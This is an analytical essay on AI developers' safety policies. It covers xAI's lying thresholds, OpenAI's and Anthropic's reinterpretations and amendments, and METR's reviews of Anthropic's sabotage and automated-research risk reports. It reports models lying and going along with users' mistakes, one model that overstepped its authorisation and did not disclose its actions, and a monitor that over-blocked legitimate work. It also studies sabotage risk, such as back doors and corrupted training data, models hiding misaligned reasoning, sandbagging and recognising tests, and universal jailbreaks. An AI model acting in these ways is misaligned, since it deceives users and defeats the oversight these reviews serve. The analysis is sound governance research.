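|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Yes |
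| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Yes |

Grok 4.1 therefore narrowly met the rule. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of the situations in which a model might lie, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate of lying with reasoning is about 46 to 52 per cent, so the test doesn't establish whether the true rate is below the limit. Grok 4.1 also went along with users' mistakes 19 per cent of the time with reasoning, compared with 7 per cent for Grok 4, but xAI had set no limit on this kind of sycophancy.

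A numerical limit also depends on the company measuring correctly. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a correction to its MASK results, made five days after the original version. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that earlier cards had reported results for requests in several languages when it had tested only the English ones. xAI deserves credit for both corrections, but nobody outside the company could have made them from the published scores.

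xAI kept the 50 per cent limit in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December version, which it said complied with California's law. The section on loss of control in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) gives no number, and the final decision now reflects an "overall judgment" of the evidence. The coding model came out before the California law took effect, so the clearest breach of the three was also the one with the least legal risk.

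### Decisions against commercial interest

Developers have also made cautious decisions that went against their own interests. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights, although it hadn't determined that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The policy then in force put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so its staff were partly following the rule, and the decision counts in favour of the rule as well as the staff.

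Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. It has since applied the same rating and safeguards to the models in its GPT-5 series. It also used the same monitoring design for GPT-5.3-Codex, where a fast filter picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower model then decides which ones are dangerous.

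OpenAI was cautious in its cyber rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the same system card contains the disputed reading on autonomy. The monitoring inconvenienced legitimate customers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about three quarters of the answers that the slower model flagged were outside the categories it was meant to detect. The proportion could be quite different in everyday use, but OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring would sometimes block harmless work.

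A company can also rate a model's risk cautiously but take a more relaxed view of its safeguards. OpenAI asked testers to find universal jailbreaks, techniques that would get dangerous answers to all six of its sample requests. In 1,375 hours, they found six that worked completely. OpenAI decided that these should not block the launch, because other protections remained and it would fix the gaps. That may have been right, since the filter was only one part of the system, but the same company made both this judgement and the risk rating.

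Astra's Critical rating in September 2026 was a bigger step, because that level can halt a model's development. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it announced preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI could have cited the unfinished rewrite to delay a decision, but it gave the rating anyway.

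However, the rating could also benefit OpenAI commercially. Rating a model critically capable of cyberattack implies that it is extremely good at cybersecurity, which some customers will pay for, and OpenAI later sold GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers under the same rating. The rating is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI was willing to lose money, although this doesn't mean that OpenAI gave the rating as advertising.

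Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of that willingness, because the model had a commercial advantage over earlier ones. But it is little evidence of how OpenAI interprets its thresholds. The company's stated reasons were that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorisation or tell users what it had done, and neither is one of the three capabilities for which the framework sets thresholds. A company that holds back unreliable products could still be lenient in deciding whether a model is dangerous.

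### What outsiders can infer

The ratio of lenient to cautious decisions is not a sound measure of a company's honesty. Companies announce their own cautious decisions because doing so makes them look good. Lenient decisions usually become known only if an outsider can compare a published rule with a published result. The Midas Project could make its case against xAI because xAI had published both the number in its rule and the number it reported as its result.

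Critics who judge companies by the number of known lenient decisions may give those companies a reason to publish less. Suppose Calder and a rival each make 40 close decisions. Calder decides 20 leniently and 20 cautiously. It announces 15 of the cautious decisions, and its system cards are so brief that outsiders discover only 2 of the lenient ones. The rival decides 5 leniently and 35 cautiously. It announces only 10 of the cautious decisions, but publishes enough detail for outsiders to find all 5 lenient ones. The public therefore knows of 15 cautious and 2 lenient decisions at Calder, and 10 cautious and 5 lenient decisions at the rival, although Calder was lenient four times as often.

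Some cautious decisions never become public either. A company might drop a project early or delay a model it had never announced. Outsiders don't know how many of the hidden decisions are cautious and how many are lenient, so the public cases can't show whether developers are lenient on average.

Individual cases can still disprove general claims. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on uncertain evidence, so developers do not always choose the reading that suits them. The case of xAI's coding model shows that a clear number in a policy is not enough to hold a company to it. The OpenAI dispute shows that a company can read one clause of a policy cautiously and another in its own favor.

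The difference between the cautious and generous decisions may come from how much of a burden each would have placed on the developer. Most of the precautionary ratings required filters, monitoring and access controls that the developer could add around a finished model. In the disputed cases at OpenAI and xAI, a stricter reading would have required something the company didn't have. OpenAI's internal monitoring was not good enough for a safeguards report, and xAI would have had to withhold its coding model or make it much more honest. This fits the earlier decision model, in which developers are less likely to make a declaration the more burdensome it is. GPT-6.1 Astra is an obvious exception, though OpenAI held it back under unusual public scrutiny. With so few cases, the pattern is only a hypothesis.

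The timing of an interpretation is easier to check than its motive. OpenAI published its narrower reading on the day it released the model that benefited from it. The company may have meant this all along, but readers have only its word for that. Courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract clause against the party that wrote it, which gives the writer a reason to be clear from the start. OpenAI had nearly ten months after publishing the framework to explain the clause, and throughout that time it had no model with a High cyber rating that would have benefited from the explanation.

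## Public commitments and the power to rewrite them

OpenAI interpreted its autonomy clause rather than amending it, so critics could still quote the original wording. If a developer instead amends the wording before a release, critics have much less to quote. Every developer with a safety policy can amend it this way, so the value of its promises depends partly on how hard they are to change.

### How a promise can bind without a law

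Outsiders can compare a published promise with what the company does. Customers, recruits and investors may also stop believing a company that breaks its promise. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that the enforcement mechanism for these policies was always that people would get angry if a company broke them.

Some promises also create legal liability. US law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has used that ban against companies that broke their privacy policies. Investors can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus. Both routes are hard to use when a company changes its safety policy, because a statement about what a company plans to do isn't false just because the plan changes later. Anthropic, for example, says it always intended its policy to be a "living document".

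The power to amend a promise weakens it. Suppose a promise obliges Calder to delay a model by three months, at a cost of $1 billion. Breaking the promise would cost $2 billion in lost customers, departing staff and lawsuits, so Calder keeps it. But if Calder can amend the promise a week before the launch, and the bad press costs only $0.2 billion, amending saves it $0.8 billion. The power to amend therefore lowers the most Calder would pay to keep the promise from $2 billion to $0.2 billion.

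### Anthropic's amendments before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained a clear promise. The company would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. It left itself an exception, which grew with later versions:

| Version | When Anthropic allowed itself to go ahead without the full safeguards |
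|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Whenever it lacks a clear lead, unless all its relevant rivals can make a strong case that they have contained the risk |

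The second version was already a large change. As GovAI points out, it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although the condition was in a footnote and many readers took the commitments to be firm.

Anthropic made two smaller amendments shortly before it needed them. The company had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 31 March 2025 it dropped this promise, saying that it added unnecessary complexity because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. About seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards, so the tests for level 4 would have been due. The same amendment added a higher threshold for weapons, so Anthropic was still thinking about the next level, but it no longer had a deadline for working out how to test for it.

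The other amendment, made on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, narrowed the standard for protecting the weights of level 3 models from theft. The earlier text excluded only theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new text excluded theft by any "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defined as anyone who has access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered theft by other employees, who would find the weights hardest to steal.

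Anthropic gave reasons for this in its changelog. It argued that a catastrophe with known weapons would require large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on everything is more likely than theft to cause that. It added that few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated research, its main worry was that the model itself might sabotage the company's work, which doesn't require theft.

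The argument has some force, but one employee who copied the weights could publish them, giving large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic couldn't recall published weights, although it can patch a jailbreak within days. The timing also suggests that Anthropic couldn't meet the earlier wording by the launch, or wasn't sure it could. It had little reason to exclude these employees that week if it already protected the weights against them.

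### When rivals' behaviour changes the rules

Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

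These conditions are better than none, especially the duty to announce the change. But OpenAI judges whether it has met them, and would do so just after a competitor had launched a product. Being "more protective" than a company with almost no safeguards is also a low standard.

The clauses become more dangerous when several companies have them. Suppose four developers each promise strong safeguards unless a rival operates without them. If one drops its safeguards, the other three can weaken theirs without breaking their promises, and each can truthfully say that another company moved first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. One of its reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety policies across the industry,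 though OpenAI's clause came ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0.

### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a specific procedure for keeping its general pledge to hold back dangerous models. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If that failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also stop training any model at least as capable as one that needed level 3 security until that security was in place.

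Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed the general pledge. Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
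- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that its own risks are contained. It will then wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race where even one competitor is careless. Anthropic expects to be in that situation, which is also when a pause would set it back the most. Under a separate promise, if a rival introduces a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

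According to GovAI, the old policy began with demanding safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if other developers fell short, while the new one begins with modest safeguards and adds to them if others do well or Anthropic is ahead. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. It gave up promises about future models, such as the promise to protect their weights from theft by governments.

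The rewrite also removed the research threshold that Anthropic had struggled to rule out two weeks earlier, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. This ended the company's obligation to explain how it had reduced the risk of misaligned models to an acceptable level. The practical loss was small, because Anthropic had already written its sabotage report voluntarily and promised regular risk reports from then on. But those reports only have to describe the risk, so Anthropic can report a high risk and still proceed.

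By November the difference mattered in practice. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Anthropic had activated part of its policy ahead of its stock market listing. This fits the company's statement in its prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research. Under the 2025 policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress would have required at least enough security to stop state-level theft. Version 3.0 instead called for ambitious security research, fuller records of internal AI development, alignment assessments, better attacks on the company's own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. The comparison is approximate because the 2025 policy measured the doubling against average progress from 2018 to 2024, while the current one uses a different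 baseline.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem, in which a careful company that pauses alone loses ground to less careful ones. It also wanted to remove the incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed, which Karnofsky described.

Anthropic also said it had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but that the evidence was too ambiguous, especially in biology, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It added that no company could meet the hardest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND has defined a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and says that reaching it isn't currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community.

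Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That option would probably have attracted less criticism, so the company deserves some credit for rejecting it. GovAI reached a similar view after considering whether Anthropic should have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. It preferred the last option, partly because it had never thought a pause was likely.

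But Anthropic's own account also contains the best argument for firm promises. The company says its old policy made it build better filters for chemical and biological weapons, because it couldn't launch certain models without them. It now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades itself. Anthropic says these goals are not "hard commitments", though it will "strive to avoid" weakening one simply because it can't achieve it.

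The early record of the roadmap is good. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original text and target date of each former goal, so readers can see whether the company changed them. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027, but reported that it had done so on 6 October. But Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and no launch depended on the outcome. It will not be clear whether the roadmap can replace the old promise until a goal conflicts with releasing a product.

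### The critics' reply

Most informed critics don't say that Anthropic should have paused just because it had promised to. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects that people had relied on it. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it was bound by the policy, often when he raised doubts about the company's role in the AI race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argues that Anthropic also used the policy to recruit people who worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate.

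Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and prefers the new policy, concedes part of this. He says much of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement, including his own. He accepts that the policy played some role in recruitment, but says its purpose was to make regulation more likely by showing that such commitments worked. An employee has little reason to volunteer such admissions, so they carry more weight than the same claims from critics.

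Thomas also says that from January 2025 staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0, and that drafts close to the final text had circulated even more widely for at least three months before it appeared. During 2025, Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy with the pledge still at the front. So employees knew the promise might not last while outsiders were still relying on it. This doesn't show bad faith, because companies discuss many ideas they never adopt.

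Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic should stop using the word "commitment" for things it can change at will. In a follow-up post two days later, he calls the new policy a plan of action whose "central principle is trust", because the company can rewrite it at any time. Thomas suggests saying that Anthropic is committed "under this policy". That wording is accurate, but it commits the company only to following its rules until it changes them.

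However, anger enforces promises unevenly. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety. If that is right, a company can avoid the penalty by promising little. Anthropic's changelogs also make its retreats unusually easy to find.

Other critics objected that Anthropic blamed a lack of political will while doing little to create it. That complaint is weaker than it was in February, because *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

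### Promises made together

A joint promise could in theory solve the problem Anthropic describes. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost Calder $1 billion if its rivals kept selling but only $0.4 billion if everyone waited. The promise works only if each company believes the others will keep it, so someone has to check that they do.

| Joint promise | What companies agreed to do | Who checks |
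|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models inside and outside the company before release, protect unreleased weights, share information about risks, publish models' capabilities and limits, and mark AI-generated content, among other things | Nobody named |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety policy with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep it below them | Nobody named |
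| White House Accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | The auditor, with a government overseer to follow |

Seven companies made the 2023 commitments, and nine more joined later. The wording was loose enough that a company could satisfy the promise of outside testing with a few days of work by a contractor. Many of the promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on sale.

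The Seoul commitments went further because they included a promise to stop. They also required each company to set its own thresholds, so a company could weaken its promise by raising them. Anthropic's version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the Seoul text, because it lets the company proceed with weaker safeguards than it recommends for the industry. Anthropic could reply that its Seoul thresholds are its own plans, not those recommendations, and nobody has the job of deciding which reading is right.

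The accord of 29 September 2026 is the first of the three to provide for an auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes it as voluntary, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Providing for an auditor improves on the earlier promises, but internal controls can work perfectly while enforcing a weak policy, as with Calder's ten-question quiz. A company can also withdraw from a voluntary accord without legal penalty.

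None of the three obliges the companies to slow down together. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option of a pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that each would join only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Nobody has offered to pause first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

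### What the scorecards measure

The joint promises mostly lack an official checker, so researchers and campaigners have tried to measure compliance themselves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the public conduct of all sixteen companies that had made the 2023 commitments, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

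The zeros are the hardest results to interpret, because a company that protects its weights well but doesn't describe how gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. A security team may have good reasons for saying little. The study is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about security. Its low scores still matter, because a promise that outsiders can't check does little to reassure rivals.

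*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice from every other policy would have scored only 52 per cent, so part of the shortfall comes from criteria that no company fully meets. The most common failings were that companies set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, didn't specify the capabilities that would make them pause, and had no systematic way of looking for unknown dangers.

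Those scores don't show whether companies kept their promises, because a company can follow a vague policy perfectly and still score 8 per cent. How bad a score of 35 per cent is depends on whether nuclear and aviation standards suit AI, and Karnofsky's argument about immature technologies gives some reason to doubt that they do.

The *AI Safety Index* covers the widest range of evidence. Its Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material up to 3 June and a 35-question survey. Seven experts graded the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where a B is 3.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, OpenAI second with 2.28 and Google DeepMind third with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

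The overall grade is a weak measure of whether companies keep their promises, because safety policies are only one of the six areas graded, alongside others such as military use and harm to current users. Even in the safety policy area, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-minus without having published a policy, partly because they had signed joint commitments. xAI, which has a policy, received a D.

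Only five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are true. It also can't always distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. A developer could therefore improve its grade by writing more or by describing its practices favorably.

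The graders have interests of their own. The institute campaigns on AI risk and gives companies credit for answering its survey. It also gives them credit for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it would be safe. One of the seven experts runs Encode, whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its autonomy clause. But the institute ranked Anthropic first in July, even though it was critical enough of the company to publish a condemnation a few months later. This suggests that its campaigning doesn't decide the ranking.

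The leading companies fall well short on all three scorecards, but the results aren't independent. All three rely mainly on what companies publish, and the institute took its indicators for safety policies from SaferAI, the organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading.

### Rules for changing the rules

Developers need some power to amend their policies. A policy written in 2023 for chatbots will be wrong in places by the time models can run companies' software for them, and nobody benefits from making staff follow a rule they know is wrong. The aim should be to make it harder to loosen a rule just when it starts to conflict with the developer's interests.

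**Notice.** Anthropic has weakened its commitment to give notice of changes. In 2025 it promised to publish each new version of its policy "before any changes take effect". Since version 3.0 it has promised to do so "prior to or on" the effective date, so outsiders may get no warning. If Calder had to give 90 days' notice, its amendment would take effect only after the three-month delay was over, and would save nothing on that model. Under the same rule, Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August, and Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the earlier security standard or wait.

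A notice period wouldn't have prevented version 3.0, but it would have let critics respond to a draft instead of a finished policy. Since drafts had already circulated among staff for three months, publishing one would have added little delay. The main drawback of a long notice period is that it also delays good changes. Developers could tighten a rule immediately and give notice only when they loosen one, but it can be hard to tell the two apart, as with Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons. The safest default would be to treat unclear changes as loosening.

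Anthropic does fairly well at giving reasons for changes to its safety policy. It keeps a changelog, publishes marked-up versions of most amendments, and devoted a section of its August risk report to changes in the policy. California's law now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their policies. But the published reasons can be incomplete. GovAI found no explanation in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy for removing radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of threats.

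A more useful rule would require the company to name the models in training or testing that the amendment affects, and to say whether each would have complied with the old text. In May 2025, readers would have learned whether Claude Opus 4 met the security standard as it stood before Anthropic changed it. This disclosure would be harder to leave out than a general argument about threats, and an auditor could check it against the company's records.

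Requiring an outside party's consent to changes is the strongest restraint, and developers have mostly avoided it. Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes, but the Trust can't block them. Version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic could also require the Trust's approval for amendments that loosen the policy.

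Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust would use such powers much, given its composition and what the company has done so far. A regulator would be more independent, but might be slow or lack the expertise to judge a technical change. A company could also avoid the procedure by interpreting its existing text more loosely, so whoever consents to amendments would also need a say over major interpretations.

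## What third-party evaluators do and what they have found

Anyone who had to approve changes to a developer's safety policy would need to know what the developer's models can do and whether its arguments about risk are sound. A few outside organisations already investigate both questions, but they can only advise and publish.

### Testing a model and reviewing an argument

Testers get access to a model and run their own experiments on it. METR, for example, measured the length of coding tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Reviewers read the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable and judge whether the evidence supports it.

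If Calder invited a tester and a reviewer, the tester might discover that Calder 3 can help with a laboratory procedure that the company's own team never tried. But she wouldn't learn how Calder monitors its customers or who can copy the model's weights. The reviewer would read about both, and might notice that Calder had tested its filter only on requests in English while claiming that it works in every language. He would mostly have to trust the score that Calder reported for the filter, though.

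The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says outsiders can check a developer's work at several levels. They can repeat its tests, ask whether those tests measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the decision. Repeating a test helps most when the score is surprising or close to a threshold. But it may require a nearly identical model and the exact instructions and marking rules, which outsiders often can't get. Following the reasoning takes less equipment and can expose a bad inference, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum concedes that reviewers who work from documents learn how safeguards are supposed to work but can't see how they perform under stress.

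METR has mostly followed the reasoning in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it has described its procedure in unusual detail.

### A review from start to finish

On 28 October 2025, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with an appendix on how it did the review. Anthropic (2025) described the risk report as practice for obligations that its policy might later include.

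Anthropic and METR first had to settle the report's scope. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might take on its own and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen, such as planting back doors in code or corrupting the training data of future models. It left out other dangers, including help with biological weapons. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the report's argument and on its planned redactions.

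The official review began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft with the planned redactions marked. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also received a critique of the report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and permission to ask Apollo Research what it had noticed while testing an early version of Opus 4.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that no version of the model had deliberately underperformed in tests. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, since they would be the first to notice a false one.

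To check the company's answers further, METR asked to interview staff who hadn't seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that employee's account didn't differ substantially from the company's. One interview is weak evidence, but a company that expects more interviews has a reason to answer carefully.

The most useful exchange was about the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out without giving them up. Anthropic first said that training had put only negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but it was wrong in the company's favour.

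METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, using "critical" only for those that would probably change the report's main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic kept improving the report in response. Readers of the published review therefore can't easily see how much the report's first draft needed to change.

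METR also assessed how extensive the redactions were, whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any hid something important to METR's own assessment. It found them small and justified. Most protected details of how Anthropic trains its models. The most important ones concerned how far Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, which METR relied on to judge what the new models could do. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said more about this in the public version. METR agreed that the estimates of that difference should stay private, but it had no way to verify them directly.

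Finally, Anthropic checked the review for confidential material, as it was entitled to do under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing. The whole process took 69 days and ended five months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale.

### Three verdicts on Anthropic

METR had seen evidence in each of its reviews that the public hadn't, and each led to changes, or at least to changes that METR expected:

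| Review | Some of what METR saw and the public didn't | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted passages, sample data from the alignment tests, internal evidence on the model's autonomy, the checklist answers | Revised its account of training pressure and said more about how the models differed |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Sent METR a revised report on 3 March |
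| May 2026: automated research | The questions in a staff survey, details of how Anthropic followed up the answers, some results of monitoring for faster AI progress | METR expected two corrections to the description of the survey |

In October, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR accepted the argument about reliability and most of the rest.

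METR's main disagreement was that a model might be able to act on a bad aim without reasoning about it. Training could make a habit of both the behaviour and not mentioning it, which METR called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. The model might also recognise a test without putting it into words, so Anthropic could be overconfident that its alignment tests had worked. METR was also unimpressed by an exercise in which auditors had correctly identified a model deliberately trained to misbehave. The misbehaviour was common and easy to trigger, so finding it was weak evidence that the auditors would catch something subtle.

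METR accepted the conclusion partly because Opus 4 was too limited for these gaps to matter much. That argument was reasonable in 2025, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

METR (2026) next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time its main objection was that the alignment tests might not be sensitive enough to catch real misbehaviour. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and thought there might be more.

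METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is useful evidence, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model. It is also better evidence about some dangers than others, because customers will soon notice a model that misbehaves often but might never see misbehavior from one that would sabotage only the company's own safety research.

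### The survey of sixteen

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR judged for the first time in this series that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion, which was that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer hard enough for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

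The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 49. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen "Unlikely", Anthropic couldn't have concluded from their answers that the chance was very low.

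The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could lead staff to understate what the model could do. Based on its own trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people accurately judge how AI affects their work.

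Five of the 16 participants didn't give the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true of all five, but Anthropic didn't ask the other 11 whether they had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, so the follow-up could only increase the number of reassuring answers. METR had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

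One of the five had also never directly answered the question. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a "no". The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

METR's deeper objection would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic tried to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but AI progress could become dangerously fast before full automation. Progress could speed up enormously if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, and people only chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed, without arguing for it, that automation of AI research would be an early indicator of automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the argument.

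METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. With only Anthropic's report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed. The May review is therefore evidence that a highly skilled developer published a conclusion on grounds that an outsider found inadequate, rather than evidence that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. The errors METR identified in the survey mostly made the model look safer.

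METR wrote this review in two versions. One covers the report as it stood on 27 April, and the other assumes that Anthropic would make the corrections METR expected, which were to clarify that one person had never answered directly and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools. The second version therefore omits one significant objection and one minor one. METR recommends the original because it describes what Anthropic first published. It had done the same for Opus 4.6 in March. Publishing both versions solves the problem from 2025, when readers could see only the corrected report.

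The expected corrections are small, and they make the description of the survey accurate without making the survey better at measuring risk. To improve the measurement, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1 per cent. It also suggested that Anthropic track the efficiency of its algorithms and its research spending, which might reveal faster progress earlier than staff opinion does.

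### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic has since written much of the 2025 procedure into its policy, including the same questions about redactions, and calls the practice an experiment. Under the April 2026 version, Anthropic sends reviewers a risk report within a week of sending it to its board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, less than half the time METR took in 2025. It removes material from the reviewers' copy only for legal reasons. Apart from confidential details, reviewers may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

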